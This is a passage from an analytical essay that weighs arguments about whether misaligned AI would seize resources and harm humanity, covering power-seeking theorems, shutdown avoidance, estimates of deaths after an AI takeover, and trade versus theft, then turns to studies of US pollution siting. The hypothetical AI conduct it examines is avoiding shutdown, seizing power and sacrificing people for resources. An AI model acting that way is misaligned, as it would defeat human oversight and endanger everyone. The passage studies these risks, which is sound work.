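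Even odds between two complete plans can still mean very uneven odds for the first step. Suppose ten final outcomes are possible, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and she can reach nine of them only by acquiring a factory and the tenth only by doing without one. She will then acquire the factory nine times in ten. Gallow's third bias covers cases like this one. But he points out that a step that opens up more choices also tends to leave more to chance, and he told a critic that he had no idea which of the two biases would be stronger in a particular decision.

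His assumption that the numbers are independent is also doubtful. Under it, Sia might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. People are likely to give machines more regular goals than that. If more paperclips are always better, then steel and energy are nearly always useful.

Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines a leading theorem of this kind, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They defined the power of a position, roughly, as the best score an agent could expect from there, averaged over the goals it might have. To define "most" goals, they took a goal and swapped its scores around among the possible outcomes. At least as many of the rearranged goals favour a position with more options as favour one with fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so staying switched on is usually better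 for the agent's goal. If staying on leads to nine possible outcomes and shutdown is the only other one, shutdown will be the best outcome for only one goal in ten.

Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing resources at other people's expense, and Turner's group only conjectured that agents would do the latter. His second is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are a hundred such states and nine outcomes outside, then by the same method of counting, the agent will enter Dreamland more than nine times in ten. Either designers can make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

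Thorstad's third objection is that real agents get their goals from training, not from having them rearranged. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearranged goals that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

These objections succeed against the counting method, but resources may be useful for another reason. Even an agent that only wanted to count sheep would need a computer and electricity to run it, so it would have some reason to protect both.

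*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) found some truth in premise 2 by comparing what an agent could achieve from different positions. Tarsney counts a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the range is wider in every direction, as it might be with more money, energy or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

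Real choices are seldom so clear, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in three. A second position lets it raise the chance of any one of them to one in two, leaving each of the others at one in six. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers the second, which gives it an even chance of getting that outcome.

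The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position could serve any goal better. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. If AI agents instead have many rivals and none can get close to absolute power, the theory predicts much less about them. Premise 2 is therefore strongest when premise 4 is true, since an AI that could gain near-absolute power has the clearest reason to seek it.

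Tarsney does not settle when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would all defer to anyone who suggested a topping, so each has absolute power over the order. But agents that want different things and do not defer must take at least some of their power from each other.

### Goals with limits

An agent may also want something it can finish, whereas Omohundro's robot is dangerous partly because its goal has no end point. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not use that time to gather resources to invest in better play. Gallow similarly imagines that Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would just delay the delivery.

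Bostrom considered an AI with a limited goal, making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the AI could use more resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time. It would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. This argument applies to an agent that pursues the last fraction of a per cent of certainty, but Grace doubts that useful machines must be like that.

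Grace describes a range of systems that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A more capable one might also control the windows. At the far end is a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees. Businesses have a reason to stop well short of this, because a machine that pursued a slightly wrong goal so aggressively would harm its owner too. But she expects them to go further than would be best for society, since other people would bear part of the harm.

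Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that although a father needs some resources to care for his children, it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. More capable agents might also have more varied goals, including a wish to avoid violence or defer to people. Svarc compares them with nation states, which plan for the long term, favour their own people and come into conflict with others. He argues that this alone does not show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity, and asks for a specific mechanism that would lead from conflict to destruction. The comparison helps in assessing premise 2 but is less helpful for the argument as a whole, because premise 5 is false of most states, which need people to work and fight for them and can face retaliation from other states.

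### The power to take, and the risk of failing

Premises 4 and 5 can also be partly true, for example when an AI has some chance of defeating humanity but cannot be sure of winning. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that such an AI is less dangerous because it is less likely to win and has less motive to fight, since cooperation looks better by comparison.

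Suppose, using invented figures, that taking everything is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and cooperating with people is worth 40. The AI will attack only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If people raise the value of cooperation to 70, it will need a chance above 70 per cent. The third route lowers the value of cooperation, since an AI that expects people to build a rival will expect less from cooperating with them.

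Industrial firms can help to test some of the five premises, but not all of them.

| Premise | Can evidence about firms test it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its goals may give human welfare no weight | Partly | Firms' choices can reveal how much weight they give their neighbours, but not what goals AI training will produce |
| 2. More resources serve almost any goal | No | Firms exist to make money, so their pursuit of it is no guide to agents with other goals |
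| 3. Humans live on resources it could use | Yes | Firms use land, air and water that people nearby also need |
| 4. It could take them | No | No firm has been able to take whatever it wanted from everyone |
| 5. Nobody could make it pay | Yes | Researchers can compare places where people can make a firm pay with places where they cannot |

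## What it would cost to spare humans

If an AI had to give up almost nothing to spare people, it would do so if it cared even slightly about their welfare, and it might do so for a very small benefit in return. The argument that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity would then apply only to an AI that gave human welfare no weight at all and had nothing to gain from people. But an AI that slightly disliked people might still refuse to spare them, despite how little it would give up.

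### The price in sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance quickly argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. In response, Yudkowsky calculated in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors, but left a hole so that light could still reach Earth, would give up about 0.45 billionths of the sun's energy. He compared this to asking the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had 170 billion dollars, for 77 dollars. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not send the money unless he had a reason to.

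Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against the people he was answering, but the same figure shows how little an AI would need to care about people to spare them. He accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive with few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, leaving aside the energy lost in growing food.

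The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the sun at Earth's distance. The actual loss depends on how the AI builds its collectors. Because Earth orbits the sun, the AI would have to leave a whole band of the sphere empty if the collectors could not move aside. The band would be as wide as Earth looks from the sun, about 0.005 degrees, and would let about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sun's output escape, nearly 100,000 times as much as a single Earth-sized hole. Collectors with engines could move aside as Earth passed, which would reduce the loss to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, plus the resources needed for the engines.

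Both figures are calculated as if the sun were a point of light. It is a disc more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, so collectors at Mercury's distance would need much larger gaps to give Earth its full daylight. A moving hole would take up about 14 millionths of the sphere, and a fixed band 0.7 per cent. More collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that missed Earth. Sparing Earth would therefore still sacrifice little energy, but it would take deliberate design and constant upkeep, since broken collectors would drift into the gap.

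### The price in time

People might die of heat long before the AI blocked the sun. Nearly all the energy industry uses on Earth ends up as heat. Extra heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, and an industry that used as much energy as Earth absorbs would warm it by roughly 50 degrees. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more important danger than the loss of sunlight. To avoid that damage, an AI would have to build more slowly on Earth or move its industry into space first, so sparing people would mainly delay it.

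The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Christiano's range is similar, from one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

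Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more of an AI's resources than keeping people alive in shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take only about a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters.

Greenblatt then estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. His definition of death includes being changed beyond recognition by an AI without consent. He calls the topic very speculative, and his figures are guesses.

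| Cause of death after an AI takeover | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | no figure | 5% | about 25% |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| All causes together | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

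Most of the extinction risk in these estimates comes from industrial expansion, which would kill people as a by-product. Deaths in the takeover would mostly be a means to an end, because killing people can make it easier to win or keep power. The last cause includes hostility, but also AIs that want to remake people without any ill will. On Greenblatt's guesses, then, hostility would account for only a small part of the danger.

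He may give too much weight to outcomes in which a large share of people die and the rest survive. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and either they would win or the AI would have a new reason to kill them all. If so, a takeover would more often end with very few people dead or with everyone dead.

### How slight care could fail

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give a roughly 70 per cent chance that an AI would have the motive and that it would be enough.

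The estimate of a billionth assumes that the AI values resources in the distant future almost as much as resources now, but an AI might be impatient. If it discounted the future by 5 per cent a year, as a company might, waiting a month would lose it about 0.4 per cent of everything it valued. That is about four million times the estimate, and a slight concern for people would not be enough to make the AI accept the loss.

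Several AIs might also be racing each other. As a group they would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but one of them could lose most of its share if a rival got there first. Each might prefer to spare people but be unable to do so without falling behind, like a factory owner who would fit filters if his competitors had to do the same. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, more likely than an AI wanting people's resources and giving people no weight.

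Finally, an AI might never get round to sparing humans. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities that have little to do with their other work. Yudkowsky similarly points out that Arnault would run out of money before buying three billion things at 77 dollars each, and that there are far more things than that he could buy. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI already planning a huge industrial expansion.

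### Whether an AI would care slightly

Christiano argues that AIs may care about humans enough to spend a tiny share of their resources on them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He estimates that humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker beings that happen to be around. Humans are the only clever species we can observe, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

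Christiano also sees reasons to expect AI systems to care somewhat about humans. They learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and their training rewards them for at least appearing kind. If an AI ends up with a large and messy collection of preferences, as people have, one of them is more likely to favour the weak. Training would be unlikely to remove a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy. Even so, he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about one half.

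Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depends on a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who was owed what, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would have a different history, so he thinks it would almost certainly lack this kindness. Christiano replied that if ten different accidents all made people kinder, kindness must be fairly easy to produce, and an AI's history would contain accidents of its own. But he found one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

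Soares has a different objection, that an AI might care about people in a way that did them no good. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. He and Yudkowsky imagine an AI with a small preference for "free people getting what they want" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

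The AI's other preferences could also distort a small preference for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly remove whatever it disliked about them.

Christiano replied that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else or leave it alone. Soares conceded that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them, rather than kill them. But in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky still call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone.

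Christiano is more convincing about survival. Nearly everyone wants not to be killed, and says so, so even an agent that cared about people only crudely should recognize that wish. Soares's examples are more convincing about the kind of life that would follow. The way people treat animals supports both of them, because people spend money on protecting animals and also raise billions of chickens in misery to make eggs a little cheaper. Their concern protects animals when it costs almost nothing, but often fails when people have something to gain.

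### Whether trade could replace care

An AI that gave no weight to human welfare might still leave people alone if they had something to offer. The economist Henry Thompson examines this possibility in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, using four models, each giving people less power than the last. In all four, the AI wants zinc that people own and must decide whether to buy it or take it.

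In the model where people are strongest, their governments can punish theft. The AI then buys the zinc if people would lose less from punishing it than from the theft. If they would lose more, the threat isn't credible and the AI steals the zinc.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can flee to them. An AI that takes everything this year will get less in later years, because some of the people who produce the zinc will have left. It might do better to take a smaller share each year, which Thompson calls skimming. It will skim if

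δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by taking everything, T is its yearly income from skimming, s is its yearly income after people have fled, and δ is the value it puts today on one unit of income next year. Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. The AI will skim if δ is at least 4/8, so it needs to value next year's income at only half as much as this year's.

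The same formula applies when there is one dominant AI and people have nowhere to flee. In this case, income falls after a theft because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. A patient AI would therefore tax people, like a dictator who expects to rule for a long time. It might even limit its own powers to encourage them to produce more.

In the last model, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, so that there is nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery and would gain more from the trade than from ignoring people.

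Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI cares only about the near future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a program that can be copied has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that building short-sighted AIs as a safety measure could backfire. Greenblatt sees an advantage in impatience, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal. Both could be right, since impatience might make a takeover less likely but more destructive if it happened.

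Thompson's result also depends on a fourth condition, that the AI gets less zinc without people than with them. Stolen zinc may run out, but an AI with its own machines could mine more. Suppose its income without people was 7 a year instead of 2. Taking everything would then always beat skimming, which brings in only 6 a year. A patient AI would have even more reason to take everything, because it would put more value on the extra years of mining. Whether trade protects people therefore depends on whether their work is worth more to the AI than the resources they live on.

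### Comparative advantage and the horses

Thompson thinks human work would keep its value because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains it with a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at everything, including winding yarn. The master still leaves the winding to the apprentice because it would take time away from weaving. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might similarly leave zinc to people and save its computing power for designing spacecraft.

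In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

But this shows only that trade is better than no contact. If Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would gain twice as much from conquest as from trade. Yudkowsky says this happened to Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. He expects a superintelligence to take Earth's sunlight in the same way, since it could presumably use that sunlight to make more of what it values than people could.

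Even if there is always some task for the weaker party, the pay may not cover the cost of keeping it alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage shows how to divide tasks to produce the most, but does not guarantee anyone enough to live on. After cars arrived, some horses could still have done useful work, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Soares notes that the horse population fell sharply and that many of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

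*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that the principle never applied to horses. Ricardo assumed that each side owned itself and could refuse to trade, so neither would accept a deal that left it worse off than not trading. Horses could not refuse. A dictator who had conquered another country might still assign its workers to the tasks they did best, but the workers need not benefit. An AI strong enough to give people orders would be in the dictator's position.

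Trade requires some protection against theft. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage would lead an AI to trade with people who already had that protection, but would not provide it. If an AI could make vastly better use of someone's resources, it might try to seize them even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success.

The case for human labour is stronger while people remain in charge. According to *AGI will not make labor worthless*, humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses, because AIs are not perfect substitutes for them and the people who own the AIs will spend some of their gains on things other people make. After a takeover, people would no longer own the AIs. The master weaver also has limited hours, whereas an AI could copy itself or build simpler machines to wind the yarn. Energy would then be the limit, and *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage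 Applies* raises the problem of people and AIs competing for it. The power and land that feed a worker could run machines instead.

Even if people remained useful, the AI might treat them as a slaveholder would. Thompson accepts this, but expects a patient AI to provide healthcare and education wherever these raised production. The example of chickens is less comforting, since farmers keep hens alive because that is the cheapest way to produce eggs, but often in terrible conditions. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that breeders have produced some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. An AI that needed people for one purpose might similarly breed or confine them to suit that purpose.

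Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a by-product. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that worse harm would give them more reason to pay. But a price that is trivial to the AI could be far more than people can afford, since the sunlight that Earth absorbs carries roughly 10,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. An AI strong enough to ignore human governments could also simply take the payment.

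Greenblatt suggests that the AI could one day meet richer aliens who valued human survival and would reward it for having kept people alive. That reward would make up for the resources the AI used to spare humans, but only if such aliens exist, care about humans in particular, and seem likely enough to the AI for it to keep people alive in the meantime.

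## Where industrial pollution falls, and four explanations

If most polluting companies are indifferent, they should pollute where land is cheap and convenient and resistance is weak, and race should matter only insofar as it correlates with these conditions. Most research on this comes from the United States, where researchers can match factories and waste sites to census records of the people nearby.

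### Exposure by race and income

*Income, Wealth, and Environmental Inequality in the United States* (Colmer, Qin and colleagues, 2024) linked federal tax returns from 1979 to 2016 to people's census answers about race and to satellite estimates of air pollution where they lived. It mainly measured PM2.5, airborne particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, which cause illness and early death. In 1984, the poorest taxpayers breathed about as much PM2.5 as the richest. By 2016, richer people breathed slightly cleaner air, but a 10 per cent higher income was associated with only about 0.2 per cent less pollution.

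Race made much more difference. At every level of income, in both years, Black people breathed more fine particles on average than white people did. In 2016 the average gap was 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre, and the average for Black people was 7.9. On a scale ranking the air people breathed from 0 (cleanest) to 100 (dirtiest), the poorest Black taxpayers were about 20 places above equally poor white ones, and the richest were 12 places above equally rich white ones. Within metropolitan areas in 1984, Black people near the top of the income distribution breathed dirtier air on average than white people near the bottom. Differences in house prices, rents, school results and crime did not account for the gap.

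Rich and poor people differ in many ways besides money, so Colmer and colleagues also looked for people whose income jumped for one year and then fell back, most of whom had probably won a lottery. An average windfall of 90,000 dollars lowered the recipient's exposure by only 0.04 micrograms, a twentieth of the racial gap. Spread over 20 years at 2 per cent interest, this comes to about 5,500 dollars a year, so it is a poor guide to the effect of much higher pay over a lifetime. But the estimates imply that raising Black people's median income to the white level would close only about a tenth of the gap. This calculation leaves out the political influence a whole group might gain by becoming richer.

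Fine particles come from traffic and many other sources besides factories. To look at industry specifically, Colmer and colleagues used a government model that scores places by the toxic chemicals that large industrial sites release. Black people again had higher scores than white people at every income level, but their scores fell steeply as income rose, and at the highest incomes the two groups' scores were almost the same. Higher income therefore seems to protect Black people from industrial chemicals better than it protects them from fine particles. But the model multiplies the amount and toxicity of each release by the number of people it might reach, so a crowded district scores higher than a sparsely populated one with the same air. Some of the apparent protection may come from richer people living in less crowded places.

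The racial gap in exposure to fine particles fell from 1.5 micrograms in 2000 to 0.5 in 2015, according to research by Currie, Voorheis and Walker cited in *The Social Lifecycle Impacts of Power Plant Siting* (Clay, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, 2025). The larger figure of 0.8 for 2016 covers only people aged 25 to 54 who filed tax returns. *The Changing Nature of Pollution, Income, and Environmental Inequality* (Colmer, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap narrowed overwhelmingly because differences in pollution between places shrank, and much less because Black and white people's positions in the pollution ranking changed. The gap could narrow without any company starting to care more about its Black neighbours. Cleaner fuels and tighter rules for power plants account for a meaningful share of the improvement.

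Heblich, Trew and Zylberberg (2021), cited by Clay and colleagues, found that historical pollution also sorted people into different neighbourhoods in England, and that the division persisted.

### Who was there first

There are four main explanations for why polluting sites end up near Black, Hispanic and poor residents. The people who choose the sites may be prejudiced. They may want cheap land close to workers and railways, which is often in poorer neighbourhoods. They may avoid neighbourhoods where residents would resist. Or poorer people may have moved in after the plant opened, because the pollution had made housing cheap.

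In the formula for choosing a site, prejudice is an unequal welfare weight, cheap land and transport raise the profit, and weak resistance lowers the expected penalty. Later migration is not in the formula because it happens after the company has built. If migration explained the whole pattern, we could not infer from the pattern why companies chose their sites. But a company that knows who has moved in still decides how much to spend on filters.

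Later migration is the easiest explanation to test because it depends on dates. Wolverton (2008), in *Effects of Socio-Economic and Input-Related Factors on Polluting Plants' Location Decisions*, studied about 360 Texas factories that opened between 1976 and 1993 and were large enough to have to report their toxic releases. She compared each factory's census tract, a district of about 4,000 people, with tracts drawn at random from more than 2,300 where the company could have built. Using recent population figures, she found that factories were more likely to stand in tracts with more minority residents and lower incomes. Income still mattered when she used figures from around the time each factory opened, but race was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced any remaining link.

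At least part of the racial pattern around these factories therefore seems to have developed after they opened. But Wolverton had to leave out about 990 factories that opened before 1976, because the 1970 census lacked much of the information she needed. They were about two thirds of the factories whose opening dates she knew, and they include all those built while racial segregation was legal.

Hazardous waste facilities have a different history. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, studied 319 commercial facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995 to treat, store or dispose of such waste. They compared people living within 3 kilometres of each site with people living further away. In every five-year period, the people living near the new sites were already disproportionately non-white when the sites opened.

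These areas continued to become less white after the facilities opened, but where Mohai and Saha had earlier census figures, they found that the change had usually begun a decade or two before the facility arrived. White residents were already leaving and Hispanic and Asian residents were already moving in, while the number of Black residents changed little around most sites. The facilities are therefore unlikely to have started the change, unless people knew years ahead that they were coming.

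Power plants fit the later-migration explanation best, although the change took decades. Clay and colleagues digitised old records of fossil-fuel plants and combined them with census figures going back to 1870. They compared counties that received their first plant between 1900 and 2020 with counties that never had one. On average, counties with larger Black populations were not significantly more likely to get a plant. Getting one raised the Black share of a county's population by only a little over one percentage point after three decades. The average increase after 50 to 70 years was 4 points in both the earlier version of the paper and the one published in 2026, and almost all of it was in counties whose first plant opened before 1950.

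Cheap housing near smokestacks can explain only part of this increase. Between 1910 and 1970 millions of Black Americans left the South, mostly for northern cities that offered better work, and many of those cities already had power plants. White residents later moved to suburbs and neighbouring counties. Counties that never had a plant were less populous, so they might have attracted fewer Black migrants anyway. The migration put many more Black people in polluted places. The share of the Black population living in counties that would fail national air standards in 1972 rose from 20 per cent in 1900 to nearly 70 per cent after 1970, while the white share stayed about the same.

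### Land, workers and railways

Costs had a large effect on where companies built. Wolverton found that in Texas, land prices, wages, workers' schooling and distance to a railway helped to predict where factories went. Early electricity companies had even less choice. In 1929, 15 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States was lost in transmission, so plants had to be near their customers, and coal made up more than 70 per cent of their operating costs. Clay and colleagues found that plants went mainly to counties with more people, manufacturing jobs and miles of railway. Better transmission lines in the late 1950s and 1960s let companies build further from their customers, often next to coal mines.

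These costs can produce a racial pattern without any prejudice. Clay's group compared counties with above-average and below-average Black populations and worked out how much of the difference in their chances of getting a plant came from practical advantages such as railways. In most decades, the counties with larger Black populations had more of these advantages. After accounting for these advantages, the group found that those counties received fewer plants than expected in every decade except the 1970s and 1980s.

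Mohai and Saha are more sceptical of explanations based on cost. Before 1981, an area's property values did not help predict whether it would get a hazardous waste facility, once they had accounted for its racial make-up, education and occupations. After that, new facilities were associated with lower property values, but racial differences remained when these were taken into account. However, house prices are only a rough guide to what a site costs, and the analysis did not include wages, railways or roads. Wolverton describes a study of industrial emissions by Kriesel and colleagues (1996) in which race and poverty stopped being significant once the researchers accounted for land costs, labour costs and the distance to a major highway. Accounting for these factors might also remove some of the racial difference around waste facilities.

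### Whether companies look for weak resistance

The economist James T. Hamilton compared three motives for building polluting facilities in poor or minority neighbourhoods. The first was prejudice. The second was that poorer people have less money to spend on clean air, so a company that has to compensate its neighbours can offer them less. The third was that some neighbourhoods are less able to organise. Their residents may object just as strongly, but they are less likely to take part in the politics or lawsuits that would make the company pay.

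In *Testing for environmental racism*, Hamilton (1995) tested these ideas on plans to expand commercial hazardous waste facilities between 1987 and 1992. The postal districts where companies planned to expand were 25 per cent non-white on average, compared with 18 per cent where they planned no net expansion. Residents' likelihood of organising against the expansion, which Hamilton estimated from voter turnout, best explained which districts companies chose.

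An indifferent company would choose this way, but so would the mildly hostile one in the four-site example. Hamilton's result therefore counts against strong prejudice more than against a slight dislike that costs nothing to indulge. His other two motives can also lead to different choices. A company that has to pay compensation has some reason to build where people mind pollution least, while one that only wants to avoid opposition may build where the harm is greatest, as long as nobody there can stop it.

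Wolverton found the opposite in Texas, where new factories were more likely to go to places with high turnout. But her turnout figures came from a handbook of county and city statistics, so they may not show which neighbourhoods within a city were politically weak. People may also be more willing to accept a factory, which offers jobs, than a waste facility. Wolverton also found that factories were more likely to go to areas with lower incomes, but that a high poverty rate either made no difference or deterred companies. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies look for the weakest neighbours. Been and Gupta (1997) likewise found that hazardous waste facilities were less likely to go to tracts with high poverty rates.

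The timing of the racial differences gives more support to the idea that companies avoid resistance. In a companion review to their study of the 319 facilities, Mohai and Saha (2015) describe their earlier research on Michigan, where racial differences in the siting of waste facilities appeared only in the 1970s, grew in the 1980s and persisted in the 1990s. Fear of toxic waste was spreading in those years, partly because of the scandal at Love Canal, a district of Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. White neighbourhoods increasingly fought new facilities. This would have raised the expected penalty for building there, and an indifferent company would have moved its plans to places where the penalty had risen less.

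Nationally, too, Mohai and Saha found that areas with larger Black populations were more likely to get a waste facility only between 1976 and 1985, once they accounted for property values, education and occupations. Before then, these areas were less likely to get one. Clay and colleagues found a similar but small effect for power plants in the 1980s and 1990s. A county whose Black share was one standard deviation higher, a common measure of a sizeable difference, was about 2 percentage points more likely to get its first plant. If open racial prejudice had been the main cause, we might expect the largest differences earlier in the century.

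Neighbourhoods that are changing quickly may be especially unable to oppose a facility, because new neighbours may not yet share organisations or leaders. Pastor and colleagues (2001) found that hazardous waste facilities in the Los Angeles area tended to go where one minority group was replacing another, even if the total minority share stayed the same. This weakness would also explain why so many neighbourhoods near the 319 facilities had started to change before the facilities arrived. But residents may have been leaving because the area was already becoming more industrial, which would attract waste companies for other reasons.

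### What would show prejudice

Power plants raise a difficulty for the argument from timing, because they benefited counties for much of the twentieth century. Early in the century, a new coal plant raised local house prices because people valued the electricity more than they minded the smoke. By mid-century, people saw the plants as a nuisance, and a new one lowered house prices. While plants were welcome, counties with larger Black populations got fewer of them than their practical advantages as sites would predict. In the 1970s and 1980s, after plants had become unwelcome, these counties got more than predicted.

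Officials and managers who gave less weight to Black residents' interests could have produced this pattern. So could indifferent ones who responded to political pressure, because a community without influence has more trouble both getting benefits and refusing burdens. Clay and colleagues suggest that unequal political power and growing awareness of pollution may explain the pattern in the later decades, but they call this speculation.

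Other evidence of prejudice comes from racial differences that costs and class do not explain. Mohai and Saha found large differences of this kind for the early 1980s. Of two census tracts with the same property values, education and occupations, the one with 10 percentage points more Black residents had about 20 per cent higher odds of being near a new facility. Mohai and Saha conclude that racial discrimination and a search for the path of least resistance best explain where the facilities went.

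Their results vary a good deal between periods, however. Hispanic areas were more likely to get facilities in most periods up to 1990, but between 1991 and 1995 only Asian and Pacific Islander areas were. Mohai and Saha write that race remained a significant predictor throughout the 30 years. For facilities that opened between 1971 and 1975, though, the Hispanic share made no significant difference once they accounted for the other factors, and areas with larger Black populations were slightly less likely to get one. A general dislike of non-white people would not obviously produce such shifts. Results also differ between cities. Pastor's group found that race predicted sites in Los Angeles better than class did, while in Denver the effect of race generally disappeared once Shaikh and Loomis (1999) accounted for class.

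A racial difference that remains after every control doesn't necessarily mean that a company cares less about one group. Mohai and Saha point out that companies without any racial hatred may use race to guess which communities will resist least. Such a company discriminates by race, but it gives no weight to anyone's welfare. It would stop if it found a better way to predict opposition, whereas a company that gave Black people's losses less weight than white people's would keep discriminating even if both communities were equally able to resist.

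### Why the studies disagree

The main studies of siting differ in what they counted as a neighbourhood, what kind of facility they looked at and when it opened.

| Study | Facilities | Area | Period | Was race linked to the choice of site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Planned expansions of hazardous waste facilities | Postal district | 1987–1992 | Yes, but residents' likelihood of organising explained the choices best |
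| Wolverton | About 360 Texas factories | Census tract | 1976–1993 | Not significantly |
| Mohai and Saha | 319 hazardous waste facilities | Within 3 km | 1966–1995 | Yes in simple comparisons; after controls, it depended on the group and the years |
| Clay and colleagues | Fossil-fuel power plants | County | 1900–2020 | Not on average, but slightly in the 1980s and 1990s |

The size and shape of the areas being compared can change the answer completely. Many early studies compared census tracts that contained a waste facility with all the tracts that did not. Tracts with facilities range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles, and in the largest ones most people live nowhere near the waste. Almost half of the facilities are within a quarter of a mile of a tract boundary, so a family across the road from one may live in the next tract and be counted as living without a facility.

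Mohai and Saha tried both methods on the same facilities. They found clear racial differences in every period with circles of 3 kilometres, but with whole tracts the differences mostly shrank to almost nothing or reversed. This gap between the methods probably explains why national studies from the 1990s, such as Been and Gupta's, found so little evidence that companies chose Black neighbourhoods. It also casts some doubt on Wolverton's result, since she used tracts too. Her finding that race mattered less at the time of siting than later is more reliable, because she used tracts for both comparisons.

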